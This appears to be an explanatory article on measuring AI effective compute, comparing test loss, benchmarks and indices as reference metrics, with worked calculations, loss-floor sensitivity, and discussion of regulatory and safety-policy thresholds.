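# Choosing a performance metric for effective compute: test loss or capability benchmarks

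## What effective compute is and why it needs a performance metric

An AI model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that a fixed, older method would have needed to produce a model that performs equally well. Researchers use it to express the gains from bigger training runs and better methods in one unit. AI companies have used it to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to need new safety tests.

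Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, nearly always floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on how regulators should use this quantity, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

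Models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ widely in capability. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model it released in 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but Epoch AI notes that the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models can also perform similarly despite using very different amounts of compute. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute.

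FLOP counts leave out what is usually called algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods or data that gives the same performance for less compute. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because Epoch AI argues that most of the gain may come from better data, meaning filtered or machine-written text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Epoch's best guess is that, including post-training, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

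### Matching a model to a baseline

The calculation starts with a baseline method, such as the standard recipe of 2020. Researchers use it to train models of several sizes, score each one on a chosen measure of performance, called the reference metric, and fit a curve to the scores. This reference curve predicts the score that the baseline method would reach with any amount of training compute. The researchers then score the new model on the same metric. Its effective compute is the amount of training compute at which the curve predicts that score. Dividing this by the compute actually used to train the new model gives the efficiency gain from its better methods.

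Epoch AI analyzed the GPT pair in roughly this way, using the relationship between compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's earlier, non-reasoning models as the curve. It estimated an improvement of two to five times a year. Over five years, that range compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold, which shows how imprecise such estimates can be even when the metric is settled.

The metric is often not settled. Suppose a new model was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The baseline would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match its test loss, but 10²⁶ FLOP to match its score on a mathematics benchmark, because the new model's developer trained it on a great deal of worked mathematics. Its effective compute is therefore five times its real compute when measured by test loss and a hundred times when measured by the benchmark, and both figures are correct. A usable statement of effective compute must name its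 metric, as in Heim and Koessler's "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss".

Thomas Larsen, in a short post on the Alignment Forum, thinks that people mostly shouldn't convert benchmark scores into effective compute. He says that people who use the term rarely state which benchmark, date or scale of model they have in mind, and that they would be clearer if they gave the scores directly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which gave the idea its present shape, offers a decent reason to convert them. Raw scores come in units that nobody can add up or compare, such as accuracy, chess-style ratings, translation scores and loss. Even within one unit the steps are unequal, since going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%. Compute is a common unit, and gains in it multiply with gains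 from hardware and spending. This doesn't address Larsen's complaint about unstated benchmarks, though.

### AlexNet and the first estimate

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, held performance fixed and measured how the computation needed to reach it fell over time. They took this approach from classical computer science, which judges a sorting algorithm by how much computation it needs to solve a fixed problem. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's "top-5 accuracy" was 79.1%, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures.

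They then trained a series of later image networks, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet's performance. They calculated this by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes needed. By 2019, the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used, because it took 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per pass. The required compute had therefore halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing hardware, would have made the same training run 11 times cheaper over the period.

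*AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's plain-language summary, compares the adjustment to correcting for inflation. A unit of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012, so amounts of compute from different years, like dollar amounts, need adjusting before being compared.

To estimate effective compute, Hernandez and Brown then asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than to "scale up" the models of 2012 to the same level. Scaling up meant adding compute, with matching increases in parameters and data, and doing some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Compute for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency gain on ImageNet up to 2018 was 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

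Hernandez and Brown called this part more speculative than the rest, and its main weakness is the metric. The 300,000 comes from the largest experiments of the time, including systems that played Go, while the 25 comes from image classification. For machine translation, they found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years, which means the compute needed halved every six months. Multiplying by 61 instead of 25 gives about 18 million. They argued that 25 was probably too low, partly for this reason and partly because no such figure counts the advance that first makes a capability possible. They guessed that simply scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to match the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute.

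The estimated pace of progress depends on the level of performance chosen as well as the task. Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, and found nearly the same pace (a halving every 17 months), but this compared only two performance levels. Using data on about a hundred vision models, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI showed that the estimate can vary by around a factor of ten with the threshold. If the threshold is low, old models need only a little extra compute to reach it, so better methods seem to matter little. If it is high, old models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to methods. Their own estimate, which uses a statistical model to average over thresholds, is that effective compute doubles every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months that includes the original estimate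 of 16 months.

The founding paper's 44-fold figure measures how much less compute new methods need to reach an old level of performance, but the paper defines effective compute by how much more compute old methods would need to reach a new level. Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that people often treat these two quantities as the same, though they may differ, and that there is little experimental evidence on the size of the gap. Later experiments suggest it can be wide. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of loss and 29 times more efficient at a lower level, which is harder to reach.

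In the extreme case, there is no finite number to find. The cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all, and some newer models reach scores that were close to impossible for their predecessors at any price. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI models can do, makes this point about the cost of running models, but the same logic applies to training.

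### Loss, benchmarks and indices

Candidate reference metrics fall into a few families. The most technical is loss, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, on average, so lower is better. Training loss is measured on the text the model learns from. Validation loss is measured on text held back from training, which developers use to check their settings as they go. Test loss is measured on text used for neither training nor tuning, so it is the least likely of the three to accidentally overstate the model's performance.

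A benchmark, such as ImageNet or MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is the share of photographs a model labels correctly in ImageNet, or of questions it answers correctly in MMLU, so a layperson can understand it.

An index combines many benchmarks into one estimated score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses such a score to estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach a given level of estimated capability. With an index, no single benchmark has to stay useful for the whole period, which matters when models quickly master individual benchmarks. For example, models reached human level on GLUE, a language benchmark, in nine months.

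Heim and Koessler place the possible metrics on a spectrum from training, validation and test loss to capability benchmarks. Loss scales more smoothly with compute, is easier to measure and verify, and depends less on context, but it may be a poor guide to real-world impact. Benchmarks are closer to real use, but scores may rise suddenly as compute grows, and a benchmark can be "reductive", narrowing a broad ability to one test. Effective compute has the strengths and weaknesses of the metric it is based on, so using a benchmark makes it as good a proxy for risk as that benchmark. Heim and Koessler think effective compute based on loss is about as good a proxy as plain training compute, though the name obscures this.

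The same paper has a first-pass rating of possible regulatory metrics, four of which bear on the choice:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Externally verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
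| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings only partly fit the spectrum. Loss is rated easier to measure and harder to game than capability evaluations, as expected. But the two have the same rating for correlation with risk, so the ratings don't show the supposed advantage of benchmarks. Loss also has a better rating than training compute on this criterion, although the text treats them as equals. The categories are coarse, and perhaps nobody should rely on them. Still, the main argument for accepting the other faults of benchmarks is that they are more closely related to risk, and that claim needs its own evidence, as does the claim about smoothness.

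The spectrum has no separate position for an index that combines several benchmarks. Heim and Koessler hope that something similar, a "nominal basket of benchmarks", might make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. They leave open whether a basket would keep the relevance of its benchmarks without their sudden jumps in score.

### Four uses with different demands

Measuring research progress requires a metric that still works after many years and preferably shows progress even in small experiments. Loss suits this purpose. The largest networks in the scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Models of that size would score near chance on most exam-style benchmarks, but their loss still falls measurably as compute grows.

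Forecasters want a metric their readers can interpret. Even an exactly correct prediction of test loss in 2030 could leave readers unsure what the model can do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead model METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They treat it as a function of training compute and algorithms, and examine how slower compute growth would affect it.

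A third use is deciding when to test a model for danger. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, counted better algorithms as well as more compute as "scaling", and committed to periodic tests for warning signs. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's early policy set the trigger at a twofold increase. A company needs to measure effective compute often and with little effort, which favours loss. It also needs the measure to rise when the model becomes more dangerous. Larsen makes the good objection that letting a model reason step by step, or wrapping it in software that helps it act, can raise its performance on tasks without improving its loss. Of the three companies, only Anthropic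 named a metric, and it gave test loss merely as an example.

Regulators have so far used raw training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Beyond Training* (2026) records that this threshold is in force. The American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP ended when the government revoked the executive order behind it. An outsider can check a FLOP count from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. To check effective compute, they would need the model's score, the baseline's curve and probably some of the company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute for the time being. A developer facing a legal threshold also has a reason to score badly on purpose, which is far easier to do on a benchmark than on loss.

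## Calculating effective compute from a chosen metric

### The procedure

After choosing the metric, the analyst has to specify a baseline method and its date, because "a transformer" is too vague. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and relatively little on more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in the study usually called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. A baseline that follows the 2020 advice uses compute less efficiently, by a factor of about seven for a run of 10²³ FLOP, according to a formula in Gundlach and colleagues. Two analysts who both use a "2020 transformer" as their baseline could therefore differ by that factor if only one of them corrects the balance between model size and data.

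The analyst then needs baseline models at several scales, preferably ones trained for the purpose. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, tried several splits between model size and data at each, and repeated the runs from at least three random starting points. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports training 53 models for each dataset, with budgets up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, since badly chosen settings make its curve look worse than it is. For this reason, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate training recipe for every design it compares.

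The cheap alternative is to collect models that other people have published. These reach much larger scales, but they differ in method as well as size, so a curve fitted to them doesn't describe a single method. Statistical corrections for this are unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that one of his estimates assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given date, and that growth could be as much as nine times slower without that assumption.

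Next the analyst fits the reference curve. For loss, the usual shape is a power law with a floor:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α set the height and steepness of the curve, and L − E is the reducible loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard fitting procedure, which comes from Chinchilla. The procedure compares the logarithms of predicted and measured loss and limits the influence of outlying runs. It repeats the search for the best parameters from every point on a grid and keeps the best result, because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre one. Chinchilla's own curve treats model size and data separately and has five parameters, which gives a grid of 4,500 starting points.

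The analyst scores the new model on the same test and solves the curve for C:

Effective compute = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

Dividing the new model's effective compute by its actual training compute gives the efficiency gain. This gain can be misleading if the developer used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an early language model, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Epoch AI notes that such a gain doesn't help anyone reach a capability that no existing model has. An analyst should either add the larger model's compute to the divisor or say that the figure leaves it out.

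The last step is to estimate the range of error. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) combines the uncertainty in each fitted parameter with how strongly the prediction depends on that parameter. Patel and Han instead simulate many alternative sets of results, with the same amount of noise as their real runs, and repeat the whole calculation on each. Their method is easier to apply to a ratio of two compute figures. Neither method accounts for a wrong assumption about the curve's shape or a badly tuned baseline.

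### A worked example

With the parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the floor is 1.69 and the exponent α comes out at about 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues turn this into a formula that gives compute directly from loss:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and measures a test loss of 1.88 on the same kind of text as the baseline. The model's reducible loss is 0.19. The formula gives an effective compute of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model's methods are 5.3 times as efficient as the Chinchilla recipe.

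The power of 6.5 is 1 divided by 0.154, and it determines how much compute a given change in reducible loss represents. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^6.5, or about 90 times, the compute. A fourfold gain in effective compute lowers reducible loss by only 19%. For a model with a loss of 1.90, that means a fall to 1.86, about 2% of the total. A company that sets a testing trigger at fourfold effective compute, measured by loss, is therefore watching for a very small drop in loss.

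Random variation between training runs is manageable at this scale, but the curve is a bigger problem. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) puts the difference between runs with identical settings at about 0.1% of final loss. In the example, that difference is 0.0019, or 1% of the reducible loss, and it changes effective compute by about 6.5%.

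### How far the floor can move the answer

If two models have losses of 1.90 and 1.88 and the exponent is held at 0.154, the estimated gain in effective compute depends on the assumed loss floor. With a floor of 1.69, reducible loss falls from 0.21 to 0.19 and effective compute rises 1.9-fold. With a floor of 1.80, reducible loss falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and effective compute rises 4.3-fold. The same measurements would therefore set off a fourfold trigger with the higher floor but fall well short of it with the lower one.

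Both floors come from the same experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and refitted the curve, which gave a floor of about 1.8. It found that the original search had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding the published parameters had substantially biased the predictions. At 10²⁴ FLOP, changing the exponent by only 0.004 while holding A fixed shifts the predicted reducible loss by about 25%, which corresponds to a factor of four in effective compute.

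*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) later fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP, and got an even higher floor of 1.89 or 1.91, depending on whether the fit used the logarithm of the loss or the loss itself. With a floor of 1.91, both models in the example have losses below the floor, so neither has a defined effective compute. Refitting also changes the exponent, which here rises to about 0.2, so the same improvement at a given distance above the floor corresponds to less compute. This partly offsets the effect of the higher floor.

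Published error bars may understate the uncertainty in fitted parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals as narrow as those in the Chinchilla paper would have required over 600,000 experiments, whereas the Chinchilla team probably ran fewer than 500. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that fitted parameters nearly always depend on the range of runs included, a dependence that confidence intervals should reflect but usually don't.

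The choice of loss floor matters much less when a model's loss is far above it. Gundlach and colleagues set the floor at 1.9 and found that values from 1.6 to 2.2 made relatively little difference to their results, but their small models had losses of around 4 to 6. Modern models have losses much closer to the floor, so estimates of their effective compute are far more sensitive to its value. Readers can judge such an estimate better if they see it calculated under at least two plausible floors.

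Analysts can sometimes avoid estimating the floor. If the new model's loss falls between those of two baseline models, they can draw a straight line between the two points and read off the compute. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change to how transformers keep track of word order, does this because five baseline models are too few to estimate the floor and two other parameters reliably. Analysts should plot loss against the logarithm of compute before drawing the line. Loss falls steeply and then flattens as compute grows, so a straight line in raw compute passes above the true curve and overstates the compute the baseline would need. The error is severe when neighbouring baseline models differ tenfold in compute.

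### Beyond the largest baseline model

Interpolation fails when the new model beats every baseline model, as is normal at the frontier. In that case, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extends the line through the two nearest baseline points. This tends to understate the gain, because the real curve flattens and the baseline would need more compute than the straight line suggests.

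A straight line extrapolated from the baseline always reaches the target eventually, but the real baseline might level off first. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined in that case, while the straight-line method would still produce a number. A fitted curve with a loss floor E exposes the problem, because its formula has no valid solution when the target loss L is below E. Since the floor is uncertain, this could mean that the baseline can't reach the target or just that the fit is bad. It is more honest to report a lower bound, such as "more than 50 times", along with the largest baseline model actually trained.

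### When the gain depends on scale

So far the efficiency gain has been one number for each pair of methods. That is correct only if the two methods' curves are parallel when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The better method then shifts the curve sideways by the same factor everywhere, so a technique that gives a 2× gain in a small experiment also gives a 2× gain in the largest training run. If one curve is steeper, the gain changes with compute.

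Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function. If the old method with compute C performs as well as the new one with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. A single multiplier is the value of this function at one value of C. Treating the gain as a function instead of a single multiplier changed the apparent history of the field.

The main experiment compared LSTMs with transformers, training both at a range of sizes on the same web text with the same tokenizer and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. Reducible loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its training compute, which is why the advantage was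 several times larger at the lower of the two loss levels tested.

They also tested newer transformer components one at a time, in a model with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function (the simple operation applied inside each layer) made training 17% more efficient, and a newer way of encoding word positions made it 44% more efficient. Changes to the learning-rate schedule improved efficiency by less than 5%. Reverting four such components together barely changed the slope of the curve, so these gains seem independent of scale.

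Switching from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's helps more as compute grows. By the paper's formula, the switch multiplies effective compute by about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 7 at 10²³ FLOP. The gain would have been small in experiments of the size run in 2020.

The paper's goal was to explain a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated from published language models. The first version accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by adding its own results to estimates from other papers and extending the curves to frontier scale. The current revision accounts for 3,360-fold, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements may explain the rest. In both versions, most of the explained gain comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction.

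*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates how measuring progress against a fixed baseline can mislead. Suppose transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at 2018 scale and by ten times that factor at 2025 scale, and nobody invents anything in between. An analyst who measures progress against the LSTM will report a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the only change was that companies bought more chips.

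The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever-larger modern transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers. The constant 2× comes from assuming that mixture-of-experts gives the same gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute, to 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. A better estimate would probably give some growth against both baselines, but the wide gap between them would remain.

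The gain also depends on whether compute is held fixed. Forethought reports, from the paper's first version, a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did historically. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold. A regulator who wants to know how quickly a fixed compute limit will become less effective needs a figure like the second, but calculated at the limit's level of compute.

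The direction of these results seems sound, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions reach 10²³. The paper's own sensitivity test shows how much this extrapolation matters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold.

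The baseline's settings also affect the estimate. LSTM users at the time relied on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorizing a small dataset. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own curve, the same improvement would take roughly eight times the compute, about as much as the transformer's whole advantage in the smallest comparison. Gundlach and colleagues rightly used the better setting, but they acknowledge that an even better one may exist, which would shrink the transformer's advantage.

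Results from larger models provide some support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the translation results in the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 23 times less than the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ used by a leading earlier system. The larger one matched another earlier system with 52 times less compute. These advantages are large and appear at scales well beyond the LSTM experiments, although the metric was translation quality and the comparison systems were different.

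Another complaint is that the experiments covered too few techniques. According to a forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, they tested six of more than 40 innovations. The reply lists many from recent Chinese models, but most of these came after mid-2023, outside the period the paper covers. They are a good reason not to use the paper's figures to estimate progress today.

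### Multiplying gains from different years

Published estimates of long-run progress often multiply yearly gains, so a threefold improvement each year becomes a 27-fold improvement over three years. This works if every yearly gain is measured at the same score, a condition that people rarely state. Suppose reaching a certain score takes 900 units of compute with 2020 methods, 300 with 2021 methods and 100 with 2022 methods. Each yearly gain is 3×, and their product, 9×, equals the gain from 2020 to 2022. The 300 cancels out because both ratios use the same quantity, the compute that 2021 methods need to reach that score.

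If the metric changes from year to year, the intermediate terms don't cancel, so the product of the yearly gains may not measure the overall gain. Suppose researchers make translation ten times more efficient in one year, programming ten times in the next and mathematics ten times in the third. The product is 1,000, but there may be no task on which the gain is 1,000-fold. The final methods might be only ten times more efficient than the original ones on each of the three tasks. The problem is serious for AI because developers keep moving on to new skills, and a technique that helped with last year's benchmark may do nothing for this year's.

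A defender can reply that most important improvements aren't specific to one skill. The transformer still helps with translation, programming and mathematics, as does a better balance between model size and data. Gains like these carry over from year to year and will show up in a broad metric. This argument is strong for changes to architecture but weaker for training data that developers have aimed at particular tests. Some gains also fade with scale. Forethought cites work which found that filtering the training data helps small models but hurts once there is enough compute.

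Multiplying separate gains can overstate the combined gain, even when they are measured with one metric and they last. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from four transformer components, they got 3.55×, but changing all four together gave only 1.33×. For the change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare testing components separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much the newer engine contributed.

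Double counting inflates the product further. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the growth in its compute, it counts the same operations twice. Effective compute starts from the operations actually performed, so the efficiency gain shouldn't include improvements in how fast the chips run.

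The best option is to compare the first and last methods directly instead of chaining intermediate comparisons. Patel and Han did this for public training recipes and datasets from 2019 and 2025, using ten fairly easy benchmarks. Measured separately, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to 44-fold. Measured together, they gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Progress did compound on a fixed metric, but the total was about a third of what multiplication suggested. The discrepancy would have been easy to miss, because the two kinds of improvement had looked almost independent when the researchers compared benchmark scores.

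## Using loss as the metric

### Training, validation and test loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity would be 4, as if it were picking at random from four tokens.

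Training loss is computed during the training run, so it needs no separate evaluation. Developers of large models often train on their data only once, so each passage is new to the model when it makes its predictions, and training loss stays close to the loss on unseen text. When data is repeated, training loss falls below the loss on unseen text because the model has partly memorized the repeated passages. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a report that GPT-4 was trained on its text twice and its code four times.

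Training loss also depends on the current training data. Many developers switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts near the end of training, and a lower loss there may only mean that the new texts are easier to predict. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes an experimental language model whose task scores rose as loss fell in the first stage of training. In the second stage, lower final losses went with worse scores, probably because the second-stage data didn't resemble the tasks.

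Using validation loss avoids rewarding memorization, but developers also use it to choose settings, and the setting that scores best out of many does so partly by luck. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, scores each model at the point late in training where its validation loss was lowest, which makes every model look slightly better than it is. A large validation set keeps this effect small within one project, but a team that uses the same validation text for years will gradually select methods and data that suit that text.

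Test loss has neither problem as long as the test text stays out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee for public text. WikiText, a long-standing test set, consists of Wikipedia articles, and many training sets include Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues cite a re-implementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its developers included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in a training set of the same size. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. At that rate, this one change in the training data lowered perplexity as much as nearly four years of progress would. Some of the gain may be real improvement and some may be familiarity with the style of an encyclopedia, or even with the test articles, and the perplexity figures can't separate the two.

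### Why loss falls smoothly

A loss figure averages over many predictions. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) scored models on 5,000 sequences from each of five collections of text. At a thousand tokens per sequence, that is five million predictions per collection. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the average over five million independent tokens has a random error of about 0.001. Tokens in the same passage aren't independent, so the true error is larger but still small. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has a random error of about 1.6 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right.

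Loss also measures improvements too small to change a model's answer. If a model raises its probability for the right token from 1% to 2%, the loss on that token falls by 0.69, even though the model would still choose a wrong token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with the Mamba design, an alternative to the transformer. These models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but their loss on the correct answers kept falling along the predicted curve.

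Loss averages over many skills, which smooths the curve further. A model may learn to balance brackets or add two-digit numbers suddenly, but each skill affects few tokens and the model learns different skills at different times. This is a drawback for anyone watching for a particular ability, since a jump in a rare skill barely moves the average.

The smooth curve describes well-tuned models, and small models are hard to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, using the best results from random searches over training settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a reliable curve. With 64 they could see one, but it was imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, just 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the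 best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An analyst who builds a baseline from small, lightly tuned models may therefore get a reference curve that mostly reflects bad settings.

### Converting to bits per byte

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss on a text by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model:

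bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

Suppose one tokenizer cuts a text of a million bytes into 250,000 tokens, and a model using it has a loss of 2.0 nats per token. A second tokenizer cuts the same text into 200,000 tokens, and another model using that tokenizer has a loss of 2.4 nats per token. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token, because its loss is 0.69 bits per byte and the first model's is 0.72.

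The baseline models need the same conversion, and the analyst must refit the reference curve in the new unit. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss floor of 1.69 per token, for example, applies only to the tokenizer and text they used.

Conversion doesn't correct for differences in how people run the test. According to Ho and colleagues, undoing some odd formatting in WikiText can improve perplexity by about 10%. Moving the model's window through the text in bigger steps saves money but can worsen perplexity by a similar amount, because many tokens then have less text before them in the window. Ho and colleagues estimate that each of these effects is equivalent to about a year of algorithmic progress.

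Loss also depends on context length, the amount of text a model can take into account. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context windows was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. An analyst could compare models at the same context length, but methods that handle longer texts are arguably part of algorithmic progress. The analyst should at least state the context length used.

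### Choosing the test text

Two models can change places when the test text changes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two nearly identical models with the Llama design, each with 417 million parameters and about 8 billion tokens of training text. One learned from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The other learned from a version of The Pile without copyrighted material. The Pile mixes web pages with code, scientific papers and other sources. Their losses were:

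| Test text | Model trained on C4 | Model trained on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| The Pile | 4.05 | 2.75 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.29 | 3.32 |
| RefinedWeb (general web pages) | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| SlimPajama (mixed sources) | 3.57 | 3.49 |

Each model has a much lower loss on the kind of text it trained on, and their losses are close on the other three. Because a small change in loss represents a large change in compute, loss on C4 and loss on The Pile would give very different figures for effective compute.

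A weighted mix of domains is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic has planned one for its safety policy. The analyst measures loss on, say, web pages, code and scientific papers, multiplies each loss by a weight and adds the results. The choice of weights can determine which model has the lower combined loss. In a mix of only C4 and The Pile, the first model has the lower loss if C4 gets more than about 71% of the weight, and the second does otherwise.

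Unless someone deliberately sets each domain's weight in the test loss, the weights follow the developer's training data. Most validation sets are a random slice of the training mix, so a developer who trains on 5% code gives code 5% of the weight. The average loss can then fall even if the model gets worse in a small domain. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* notes that this can happen with code. For comparisons between companies, someone other than the developers should fix the weights in advance and publish them. The right weights depend on the purpose. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want far more code than a random sample of the web contains.

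Raw losses are also awkward to average, because some kinds of text have a lower minimum loss or more room for improvement than others. It would be safer to fit a reference curve for each domain, calculate effective compute in each, and report the spread along with the average. A result of "5 times the compute on web text and 40 times on code" is easier to understand than a mixed loss of 2.31.

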